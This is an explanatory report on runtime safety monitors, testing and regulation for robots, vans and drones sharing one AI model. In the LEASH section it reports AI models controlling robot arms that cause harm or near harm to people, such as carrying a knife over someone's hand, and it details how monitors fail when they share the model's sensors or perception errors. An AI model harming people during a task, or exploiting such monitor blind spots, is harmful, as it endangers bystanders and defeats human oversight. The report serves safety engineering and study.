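A machine can still be safe when its shared model is wrong if something else stops the wrong command. A runtime monitor is a separate component that checks commands during operation and can override them. It can stop a harmful command whether the cause is bad training data, an attacker or an unwanted goal, as long as the same cause doesn't also make the monitor's checks wrong.

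### Why a monitor needs its own measurements

In the earlier example, the van's shared model underestimates how fast people walk. If engineers add a monitor that takes the person's predicted position from the same model, the monitor also calculates that the path is clear and approves the command.

*Pre-VLA* (2026), a monitor for robot arms, uses the foundation model's own representation of the scene to estimate whether the next action chunk is safe. Reusing the representation keeps the monitor fast, and it can still catch a bad action when the representation is correct. But if the representation leaves out a person's hand, the monitor has no other way to detect the hand.

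A simple formula shows how much this matters:

accident rate = rate of dangerous commands × share that the monitor misses

Suppose the model issues one dangerous command every 1,000 hours and the monitor misses 1% of them. That gives one accident every 100,000 hours. If 20% of the dangerous commands instead come from perception errors that the monitor shares, and it misses all of those, it misses 20.8% in total. That gives one accident every 4,800 hours. Even if the monitor caught every other dangerous command, this would only rise to 5,000 hours.

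A safeguard with its own parameters is still not independent of the model if both rely on the same camera. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) describes a monitor for a humanoid directed by a language model. The monitor and the language model both get distances from the same depth camera. The monitor stops the robot if the camera disconnects, and the paper claims that no safety rule depends on the camera's accuracy. But two of the five rules slow or stop the robot when a person comes within a set distance, so a working camera that overstates distances would presumably delay both responses.

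Extra copies of the same software don't help much either. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that they remain vulnerable to design faults, and that using different algorithms or types of sensor reduces shared faults. For the van, a radar that measures the distance to whatever is ahead would be a better basis for a monitor than a second neural network processing the same images.

### From a proposed command to an override

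The standard way to build such a monitor is the Simplex design, which pairs a capable but unproven controller with a simple backup. Here the unproven controller is the shared model with its action head. When the model proposes a command, the monitor calculates where the machine would be one control cycle later. If the backup could still bring the machine to safety from there, the monitor lets the command through. Otherwise, it discards the command and the backup takes over.

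For the van, the backup is braking, and the check is:

gap ≥ vΔt + v²/2b

v is the speed, Δt is the length of a cycle and b is the braking deceleration. At 8 metres per second, with a cycle of 0.1 seconds and braking at 4 m/s², the van needs a gap of 0.8 + 8 = 8.8 metres. The person 12 metres ahead is far enough away, so the monitor lets the van continue. Once the gap falls below 8.8 metres, the monitor applies the brakes.

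This monitor treats anyone close to the path as if they were already in it. It makes no prediction about how people walk, so it can't share the model's error. But the van will also brake for people who are only waiting at the kerb, unless it approaches them slowly.

Engineers usually prove in advance that the monitor and the backup work (*A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems*, 2017). This is feasible only because both are simple. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi et al., 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace the advance proof for the backup. The backup can therefore be a neural network, which could help with a humanoid, whose balance is hard to control with simple rules.

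In the traditional design, the backup controller keeps control permanently once it takes over. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) adds a way to return control to the main controller. Without this, a delivery van could not resume its route after a cautious stop. The van also needs a larger safety margin for returning control than for taking it away, or it would keep alternating between driving and braking.

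### A speed limit that depends on distance

Near people, a sudden switch to the backup can be too crude. A control barrier function restricts commands gradually. Let h be the margin of safety, which is positive when the machine is safe and zero at the limit. The monitor allows only commands that satisfy:

dh/dt + a h ≥ 0

dh/dt is how fast the margin changes, and a is a positive constant that the engineers choose. A large margin may shrink quickly, but a small one may shrink only slowly.

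Suppose a humanoid walks towards a person who is standing still, and it must stay at least half a metre away. If d is the distance between them and v is the robot's speed, then h = d − 0.5 and dh/dt = −v. The condition becomes:

v ≤ a(d − 0.5)

With a = 1 per second, a robot walking at 1 metre per second has to start slowing down at 1.5 metres. Its speed limit is 0.5 metres per second at 1 metre and zero at half a metre. If the robot always moves at the limit, the margin is h(0)e^(−at), which shrinks but never reaches zero.

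If the person walks towards the robot at speed u, the limit becomes v ≤ a(d − 0.5) − u. For u = 1 metre per second, the robot has to stop at 1.5 metres and then back away. The humanoid in the earlier example can walk backwards at 0.6 metres per second at most, so it cannot satisfy the condition once the person is closer than 0.9 metres.

The condition also fails if the robot measures the person's position wrongly. Suppose the measured distance is too large by e. A robot moving at the limit then has speed v = a(h + e), and its true margin is:

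h(t) = (h(0) + e)e^(−at) − e

This approaches −e, where e is the error, instead of zero. With an error of 0.3 metres, the robot ends up 0.2 metres from the person instead of 0.5, and with an error of 0.6 metres it walks into them. In both cases, the monitor's log would show that the condition held throughout.

Engineers can reduce the measured margin by the largest error they expect. *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Cosner, Singletary and colleagues, 2021) develops a general version of this idea and tests it on a Segway that estimates its state with a stereo camera. For learned perception, *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2020) relates the largest error to how densely the training data covers the situation. But if the perception system misses a person completely, there is no distance to correct, so a separate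 sensor would probably help more than a better formula.

### A different fallback for each body

For most industrial machines, the backup is to cut the power. A factory arm then stops and stays still. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) points out that a walking humanoid would fall over if its power were cut, possibly onto somebody. Its safe state is standing still, which requires it to keep balancing.

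A drone that loses power at a height of 20 metres hits the ground two seconds later at about 20 metres per second. An aircraft's backup therefore has to keep it flying. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which uses a preset roll and pull-up as its backup to keep military jets from hitting the ground.

What a fallback must retain depends on how long the machine takes to reach a state that needs no power:

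energy reserve = power needed × time to reach that state

The van needs two seconds to stop from 8 metres per second, after which a parking brake can hold it. A drone descending at 2 metres per second from 60 metres needs 30 seconds. At 150 watts, the descent uses 1.25 watt-hours, less than 2% of what the drone in the earlier example uses in a 30-minute flight. If the drone first has to fly for 100 seconds to reach clear ground, the total rises to about 7%. The energy a humanoid needs has no fixed limit, because it uses power for as long as it stands.

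| Machine | Fallback | Sensing to retain | Power to retain | Control to retain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van | Brake, or pull over where possible | Wheel speed, steering angle, view of the road | Until it stops | Brakes and steering |
| Drone | Hold position, then land | Tilt, height, drift, view of the ground | Enough to fly until it lands | Rotors |
| Humanoid | Finish the step, stand, then sit or kneel | Tilt, joint angles, foot contact | Until it sits or kneels | Balance |

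None of these fallbacks requires the shared model or a network connection, so a small separate computer could run them. They still have to suit the situation, as the robotaxis that stopped in traffic in Wuhan showed.

Stopping a humanoid also takes time. Ding and colleagues put a Unitree G1 in a work area of 3 by 1.5 metres and guarded the open side with a light curtain, a row of beams that detects anyone who crosses it. They estimate a worst-case response of about 1.1 seconds, of which up to one second is the robot's own stopping time. A safety standard gives the minimum distance between curtain and robot:

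S = KT + C

K is a person's assumed walking speed, 1.6 metres per second. T is the response time, which is 1.1 seconds with a normal wireless delay. C allows for how far someone can reach through the beams before the beams detect them. Even without C, the distance is about 1.8 metres, more than the shorter side of the work area. With the longest wireless delay the system tolerates, T is nearer 1.3 seconds and the distance is about 2 metres.

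The team then interrupted communication with the robot 12 times, and each time it came to a balanced standstill within 1.3 seconds. But it stayed upright because of its own balancing software, which ran on a computer without a safety rating.

### How much testing is enough

Twelve successes out of twelve is less reassuring than it seems. If a machine fails at a rate of λ per hour, its chance of completing n independent hours without a failure is e^(−λn). Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a perfect record:

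λ = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

Under the statistical rule of three, a company needs about 300,000 hours without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a machine fails at most once in 100,000 hours. If one failure occurs, it needs about 474,000 hours in total. For 12 separate trials without a fall, the exact 95% upper bound on the fall rate is 22%, so Ding and colleagues' robot could still fall in about one in five communication failures.

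The requirement applies to each relevant body and setting, because a van's hours on a motorway are no evidence about a humanoid in a kitchen. Testing three bodies in four settings each would take 3.6 million hours in total, or about a year for 1,000 machines running ten hours a day. A hundred vans driving the same roads for an hour on one sunny afternoon don't provide a hundred independent hours. A new checkpoint restarts the count unless the company can show that old results still apply.

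An independent monitor can reduce this burden considerably. If the model runs for 3,000 hours without issuing a dangerous command, and the monitor catches all 300 deliberately dangerous commands in a separate test, there is at least 90% confidence that the model issues at most one dangerous command per 1,000 hours and that the monitor misses at most 1 in 100. Together, these limits mean that dangerous commands get past the monitor at most once per 100,000 hours on average. The 300 test commands must resemble the dangerous commands that occur in practice, including in fog or glare. If the monitor stays the same when the company updates the model, its test results remain valid.

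### Recent tests of monitors

*Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (Long, Abbeel and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that decides whether a humanoid can still stop upright. If two learned estimates both indicate five times in a row that it can, the robot tries to stop. Otherwise it switches to a mode that dampens its fall. The monitor uses joint and tilt sensors but no camera, so an error in the shared model's vision can't directly affect it.

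In simulation, the stopping policy alone succeeded in 96.4% of 179,650 trials that began from unfamiliar movements. In a separate simulated test, the monitor approved only 31 of the 797 stops that would have failed, but it also rejected 1,491 of the 15,364 that would have succeeded. The robot would have fallen in 4.9% of these trials if it had always tried to stop, and would have gone down in about 14% with the monitor. The monitor is therefore worthwhile only if a dampened fall is much less harmful than a failed stop.

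The team also ran 150 trials on a physical G1, triggering the stop near the riskiest moment of each of five movements. The robot failed in 28 of 30 trials with the hardest movement and in at most 3 of 30 with each of the three easiest, so the estimates predicted which movements were dangerous. But the researchers hadn't recorded the robot's posture and had to infer the falls from the monitor's own readings, which are weaker evidence than independent video would have been.

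*LabGuard* (2026), which turns written laboratory rules into monitors, has a similar weakness because the safety system itself counted the violations, except in one pouring test. In simulation, its monitors intervened in at most 0.5% of cases and did not reduce task success.

*Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (2026) tests a filter on a physical G1 that a person controls with a virtual-reality headset. The filter stops the robot's hand from moving towards the wrong one of two neighbouring switches, and repeating the same command does not restart the movement.

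*LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors on general AI models that control a robot arm directly. A separate model, Jev, scores the instruction, each proposed action, and each gripper opening or pour just before it happens, and software blocks anything that scores too low. The table shows how often the robot caused harm or came close to it, for example by carrying a knife over someone's hand.

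| Model controlling the arm | Simulation, without checks | Simulation, with checks | Physical arm, without checks | Physical arm, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.2% | 0% | 2 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.5% | 1.4% | 5 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.1% | 5.8% | 2 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Not tested | Not tested | 3 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Grok 4.7 | Not tested | Not tested | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 |

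The physical result for GPT-6 Astra could be chance, because no harm in 13 runs is consistent with a true harm rate of up to 21%. Across the first four models, harm fell from 12 of 52 runs to none, which is convincing for these 13 tasks. But all four models failed to complete two of the tasks, moving a cleaver around a person's hand and handing someone a knife, so the lack of harm is partly due to robots not finishing the tasks.

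Jev has its own parameters, but it receives the same camera images as the model it checks and follows the same written safety policy. Neither would detect a hazard outside the cameras' view.

### What ASIMOV measures

Safety benchmarks usually test the model's own judgement rather than an independent check on it. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, introduced version 2.0 of ASIMOV, Google DeepMind's benchmark for physical safety:

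| Material | Question | Result with models from September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 319 written scenarios based on hospital reports | Which injury is most likely? | 92.3% correct on average for three large models |
| 287 generated videos | When is the last chance to prevent the injury? | Gemini 2.5 Pro within half a second of the human answer in 56% of videos |
| 164 generated images with a robot's physical limits | Which objects can the robot handle safely? | Models broke the stated limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases |

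Gemini 2.5 Pro's average timing error was 0.75 seconds, enough time for the van to travel six metres. Smaller models generally did worse, and the models that fit on a machine's own computer are usually small.

Newer models have probably improved. Google reports significant gains for Gemini Robotics ER 2 in following safety instructions and detecting people nearby. According to Parada, a newer benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, tests whether a planning model refuses unsafe calls to a VLA, recognises impossible tasks and asks for help when uncertain.

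ASIMOV-2.0 consists of questions about text, images and videos, so it can't show whether a robot would stop in time. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) finds that existing benchmarks leave out end-to-end timing on real robots, as well as faults and disturbances at set moments. *ARC* (2026) adds that even ASIMOV-Agentic does not establish what a particular robot may do at a particular site.

Google DeepMind does not present its models as a substitute for independent safeguards. In its model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the company tells users not to use the model for safety-critical work. On its safety page, *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, it describes stopping for people as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

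### Updates, rollback and different models

A staged update limits how many machines a new fault can reach. The new checkpoint can first run without control of the machine, while software compares its commands with those of the old one. The company then installs it on a small group of each kind of machine before the rest. If a fault appears at rate λ per hour, m machines running for t hours reveal it with probability:

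1 − e^(−λmt)

A fault that appears once in 10,000 hours has a 21% chance of showing up among 100 vans within a day and an 81% chance within a week. A fault that only a power cut triggers may never show up in the vans, and they reveal little about drones.

Rollback returns a machine to its previous software version. The machine needs a stored copy of the old checkpoint and its matching action head, scaling values and controller settings, because an old model with a new head could produce wrong commands. It should switch only when it is parked, landed or sitting. The company also has to block rollback to versions with known security flaws.

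Some companies may prefer to always keep part of the fleet on an older version of the model. Those machines keep working if the new version introduces a fault, but they receive repairs later and still share any flaw that both versions inherited.

A further step is to deliberately use different models. *How VLAs Fail Differently* (2026) reports that VLAs with different architectures fail in distinctive ways. They may still fail at the same time, though, and language models from different companies often make the same mistakes. Building a separate large model for each machine would also give up most of the savings from sharing one.

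Diversity is probably most useful in the monitor, which can be small and use a different sensor from the shared model. A developer can test the monitor's independence by running it and the model on the same recordings of near misses with people and counting how often both fail to detect the person.

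## Approval and liability when one model runs several kinds of machine

A developer that has tested a new checkpoint must still meet legal requirements before installing it. The law treats the van, the drone and the humanoid as three separate products, and apparently no authority in the EU or the United States approves a shared robot model on its own.

Suppose the developer retrains the shared model so that it no longer underestimates how fast people walk. The developer wants to install the new checkpoint in a driverless delivery van, a parcel drone that flies beyond its pilot's sight, and a warehouse humanoid, without changing their action heads or low-level controllers.

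### The van

In the EU, a driverless van needs type approval, a decision by a national authority that covers every vehicle of the same type. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), since amended, sets the rules for fully automated vehicles in predefined areas, on fixed routes and in car parks. The authority or its technical service assesses the manufacturer's safety documents and the vehicle. The manufacturer must show that the system is no riskier than a manually driven vehicle in comparable situations, and report on its safety once it is in use.

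Vehicles belong to the same type only if they share "the system characteristics and design" of the automated driving system. The definition doesn't settle whether new parameters in an unchanged network count as a new design. Under the EU's general type-approval law, the manufacturer reports changes to its original documentation, and the authority decides whether to accept them based on the documents, repeat tests or require a new approval. This update changes how the van predicts pedestrians, so the authority would probably repeat at least the pedestrian and braking tests. No rule lists the tests required after a parameter update, so this is a legal interpretation.

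In the EU, either national authorities or the Commission can order a recall. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so NHTSA would not assess the update in advance, but it can order a recall if it finds a safety defect, including one in software. Some states also require permits for driverless vehicles.

In June 2026, the United Nations forum for vehicle rules adopted common requirements for automated driving. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), these rely less on pass/fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, in-service monitoring and a safety case. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) defines a safety case as a structured, evidence-based argument that a vehicle is safe enough to market. A developer would therefore have to update the van's safety case whenever a new model checkpoint undermined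 part of it.

The requirements exist in two versions because countries belong to different agreements. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* explains that countries in a 1958 agreement recognise one another's approvals. A 1998 agreement, which includes the United States, China and Canada, does not provide for mutual recognition.

Neither version bound manufacturers directly in December 2026. Under a United Nations notice (2026), countries in the 1958 agreement have six months from 30 July 2026 to object to UN Regulation No. 185, so it can't take effect before the end of January 2027. Stopping it would take objections from more than a fifth of the 62 countries, or at least 13. The version under the 1998 agreement has no effect on manufacturers until a country adopts it through its own process, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical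 Regulation* (2026).

China is preparing its own mandatory standards. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that they will add more detailed requirements for Level 3 cars, which need a person ready to take over, and Level 4 cars, which don't. *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (王, 2026) adds that the draft, which included standard test scenarios, was complete by June 2026 and awaiting approval. A new checkpoint may therefore have to pass more fixed tests in China than under the UN rules.

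### The drone

EU drone law regulates the operation as well as the aircraft. Its "open" category allows low-risk flights without prior authorisation but excludes autonomous flights and flights beyond the pilot's sight. A delivery company therefore normally needs an authorisation in the "specific" category, which it gets by submitting a risk assessment to the national aviation authority. For riskier operations, the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, also examines the drone's design, and the riskiest require a certified aircraft.

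The operator has to apply again after a significant change to the operation or to the safety measures in its authorisation. The new checkpoint probably changes one of those measures if the operator relies on the shared model to keep the drone away from people on the ground, but it may not if the operator relies on a fixed route over empty land and a separate parachute system. The same checkpoint could therefore need approval for one operator and not for another. This is again an interpretation, but it gives operators a good reason to keep safety measures independent of the model.

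The authority would want new evidence for whatever the change affects, such as how the drone detects people before landing. It can suspend or revoke the authorisation, and EASA can restrict designs it has certified.

In the United States, ordinary commercial drones under 55 pounds need no airworthiness certificate, but the pilot has to keep them in sight. Longer delivery flights need further permission from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and the conditions of that permission determine how a model update affects approval. The FAA can ground drones by emergency order. China requires airworthiness certification for medium and large civil drones and sets mandatory product standards for smaller ones.

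### The humanoid

A humanoid in a warehouse counts as machinery in the EU. Under the Machinery Regulation, which replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027, most manufacturers can still assess their own machines, but an outside body has to assess systems with "self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to perform safety functions.

Whether this covers the shared model is debatable. The model's parameters stay fixed during operation, so a manufacturer could argue that its behaviour doesn't evolve. If a conventional safety controller stops the robot near people, the manufacturer could also argue that the model performs no safety function. The manufacturer might then carry out its own assessment of the whole robot, even though a model with billions of parameters directs it.

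Under the regulation, a physical or digital change counts as a "substantial modification" only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it and it creates a hazard or increases a risk enough to require new protective measures. On a plain reading, a planned update by the manufacturer does not meet this test, even if it replaces every parameter, though the manufacturer must still keep the robot compliant. A warehouse owner who installs another company's checkpoint could well meet the test, and would then take on a manufacturer's duties.

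For this update, a careful manufacturer would repeat the tests of how the robot slows down and stops near moving people. The law largely leaves that choice to the manufacturer, but national market surveillance authorities can order a recall if the robot turns out to be dangerous.

The United States has no general approval system for humanoids. OSHA, the workplace safety agency, can act against employers, and the Consumer Product Safety Commission can order recalls of robots sold for the home.

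| Machine | Who assesses it in the EU | What triggers reassessment | Who can order a recall or grounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van | National approval authority | A change to what the manufacturer documented, with the authority deciding what to retest | EU: national authorities or the Commission. US: NHTSA |
| Drone | National aviation authority, and EASA for riskier operations | A significant change to the operation or its listed safety measures | EU: national authorities, and EASA for designs it certified. US: FAA |
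| Humanoid | Usually the manufacturer | An unplanned change that adds risk and requires new protection | EU: national market surveillance authorities. US: consumer safety commission, for home robots |

The humanoid is the least mature of the three machines, and it gets the least outside scrutiny before an update.

### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act applies its rules for high-risk systems directly to some products, such as medical devices, but leaves the details for cars and aircraft to the laws for those products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* moved machinery into this second group in July 2026, so none of the three machines now falls directly under the high-risk rules as a vehicle, aircraft or piece of machinery.

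The amendment creates a stronger obligation for machinery than for aviation. By 2 August 2028, machinery law must include health and safety requirements that reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as risk management, human oversight, logging and the reporting of serious incidents. Aviation rules only have to take the AI Act's technical requirements "into account", and the amendment sets no date for this.

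The 2028 machinery requirements will cover only high-risk AI. An AI component counts as high-risk if it is a safety component and the product containing it needs third-party assessment. The amended definition of a safety component includes any component whose failure endangers people, which probably covers a model that moves a humanoid among warehouse workers. But the model may not count as high-risk if a separate controller performs the safety functions and the manufacturer can therefore lawfully assess the robot without a third party. No court appears to have settled this question, and the answer could determine whether the requirements apply to most humanoids.

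### When the supplier of the model has duties

The shared model may come from a different company than the machines do. That supplier has its own duties under the AI Act if the model is a general-purpose AI model, meaning one that displays significant generality, competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks and can be built into many different systems.

A model that controls vans, drones and humanoids seems to fit those words, but guidelines the Commission first published in July 2025 use a narrower indicative test. Under that test, a model should have taken more than 10²³ arithmetic operations to train, and it should be able to generate text or speech, or to turn text into images or video. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token, so a model with 16 billion parameters passes the compute threshold after about a trillion tokens.

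Cosmos 3 generates video as well as actions, so it would probably qualify. A policy that outputs only motor commands probably would not, however many machines it controls. It is unclear whether a world model like X-World would qualify, because it generates video only for driving. These are interpretations of guidelines, which do not bind the courts.

Fine-tuning an existing model usually doesn't create new duties of this kind. The guidelines suggest that a company becomes the provider of a new general-purpose model if its changes use more than a third of the computation that trained the original. NavFoM's training took 4,032 processor-hours, or about 6 × 10²¹ operations if each processor performs 4 × 10¹⁴ per second. That is only about 2% of the roughly 3 × 10²³ operations used to train its starting model, Qwen2-7B.

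Providers of general-purpose models have to document them and give companies that build on them enough information to understand the models' abilities and limits. Models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations are presumed to pose systemic risks, and their providers also have to evaluate and reduce those risks and report serious incidents. Few robot models are likely to have been trained with that much computation yet.

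A supplier whose model falls outside the definition may have much weaker duties to the machine makers. For high-risk systems, the AI Act requires component suppliers and manufacturers to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the manufacturer needs, and the July 2026 amendment adds fines for breaches. But the agreement requirement does not apply directly to drones, humanoid robots or vehicles, and it is not among the rules that machinery law must reflect by 2028. A humanoid maker should therefore secure access to test results and fault reports in its contract with the supplier.

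### Who pays after an accident

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. It treats software as a product and lets injured people claim compensation without proving negligence. They normally still have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage.

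If a van hits a pedestrian because of a flaw in the shared model, the injured person can claim against the van maker and, if the model is a defective component, against the model's supplier. Either may have to pay the full amount and then seek a contribution from the other. The supplier has a defence if the van's design or the van maker's instructions caused the defect, for example if the van maker required the wrong scaling values.

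A court can order a company to disclose evidence. It can also presume a defect or causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. This matters for a shared model because an injured pedestrian can hardly trace an accident through billions of parameters. A supplier will be in a stronger position if it can show exactly which checkpoint was running and how it behaved in tests.

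The directive exempts free, open-source software that developers supply outside a commercial activity. A company that builds an exempt model into a van is still liable for the van. It is less clear whether the exemption covers a robot manufacturer's open model if releasing it helps sell the manufacturer's robots.

In the United States, product liability is mainly state law, and courts have disagreed about when software counts as a product. The van clearly counts as one, so a product liability claim is easier to bring against its maker than against the software's developer.

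### What one safety standard can take from another

Safety standards turn these broad legal duties into engineering work, but each field has its own:

| Field | Main standards | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Road vehicles | ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 | Faults in electronics and software, and hazards that arise without a fault, such as a missed pedestrian |
| Industrial robots | ISO 10218 and ISO 13849 | Safe robot design and installation, and the reliability of safety controls |
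| Balancing robots | ISO 25785-1, in development | Robots that need active control to stay upright |
| Aviation software | DO-178C | Tracing software to its requirements and testing it with a rigour that depends on the danger of a failure |

DO-178C is especially hard to apply to a learned model. An engineer can trace a line of ordinary code to a requirement such as "do not descend below 30 metres", but no single parameter in a neural network corresponds to that requirement. Standards bodies are working on additional methods for machine learning in aircraft.

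Required failure rates also differ widely between fields. A common level for robot safety controls allows up to one dangerous failure per million hours. The strictest automotive level allows about one per 100 million hours from random hardware faults, and a catastrophic failure of a large passenger aircraft must be rarer than one per billion flight hours. Under the rule of three, demonstrating these rates by testing alone would require 3 million, 300 million and 3 billion failure-free hours. Small drones face lower requirements than passenger aircraft, but enough test hours for one field may be far too few for another.

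Some evidence should carry over well from one kind of machine to another. All three assessors need to know where the training data came from, how the supplier controls changes, who can sign an update and which faults the supplier already knows about. Tests of how well the shared model detects people could also help all three if the tests include each machine's cameras and viewpoints. Stopping distance, balance and response time depend on the machine, so evidence about them carries over very little.

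### One assessment of the model, or three of the machines

The best argument for assessing the shared model once is that someone who assesses only the machine may never see the cause of a fault. A specialist with access to the supplier's data could find the mistimed training videos behind the walking-speed error, while a drone assessor could run hundreds of successful flights without noticing anything wrong. A single assessment would also save three authorities from asking the same questions, and there may be too few machine-learning experts for each to do so separately.

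The argument for assessing complete machines is that the danger of a model's error depends on the body it controls. With the person 12 metres ahead, the walking-speed error caused an accident only for the van. An approval of the model alone would not cover the van's brakes. It could also make all three authorities less careful, so that a mistake in one assessment affected every machine.

A combined approach seems better than either alone, and it has precedents. ISO 26262 lets a supplier develop a component without knowing which car will use it, if the supplier states its assumptions and the carmaker later checks them. Under a similar FAA procedure for reusable software, the developer specifies which evidence carries over to another aircraft and what the next user still has to show.

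The supplier of a shared robot model would give assessors a file on the model's data, training, known faults and limits. The file might state that the model's predictions are valid for people within 40 metres, in daylight, with images less than 200 milliseconds old. The makers of the van, drone and humanoid would each have to show that their machine stays within those limits and is safe when the model is wrong. After an update, the supplier would state what had changed, and each authority would choose its own tests.

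Authorities would also need to know where each checkpoint is running. The EU rules for automated vehicles already provide for a software identification number, which the manufacturer defines. But two manufacturers can give unrelated numbers to systems that contain the same shared model, and the rules don't cover drones or humanoids. A common register would need at least:

- a unique fingerprint of the checkpoint, calculated from the file, and the checkpoint it came from
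- the versions of the action head, scaling values and low-level controller
- the type of machine, the number in use and how many have installed the latest repair
- a person at the supplier and at the manufacturer who can stop an update

The register needs an entry for the earlier checkpoint because even slight fine-tuning completely changes the file's fingerprint. Without that entry, authorities could not find related copies that might share a fault. Much of the register should probably stay confidential, since a public list of machines without the latest repair would help attackers.

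Shared incident reports would make the register useful. Suppose each authority investigates after three similar reports, and a flaw causes two incidents with vans, two with drones and one with a humanoid. No authority would investigate on its own, but if they pooled their reports, they would have five about the same checkpoint. Each report would need the checkpoint's fingerprint, the sensor data, the model's proposed command and what the machine did, including any intervention by a monitor. Near misses should be reported too, because a monitor that works well can hide a decline in the model by preventing accidents.

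If NHTSA or a European authority stopped the use of the van's checkpoint, it should alert the other authorities within hours. They should then decide separately whether to ground the drones or stop the humanoids. An automatic order to stop everything would be simpler, but it could put a hovering drone or a walking humanoid at more risk than the original fault would.
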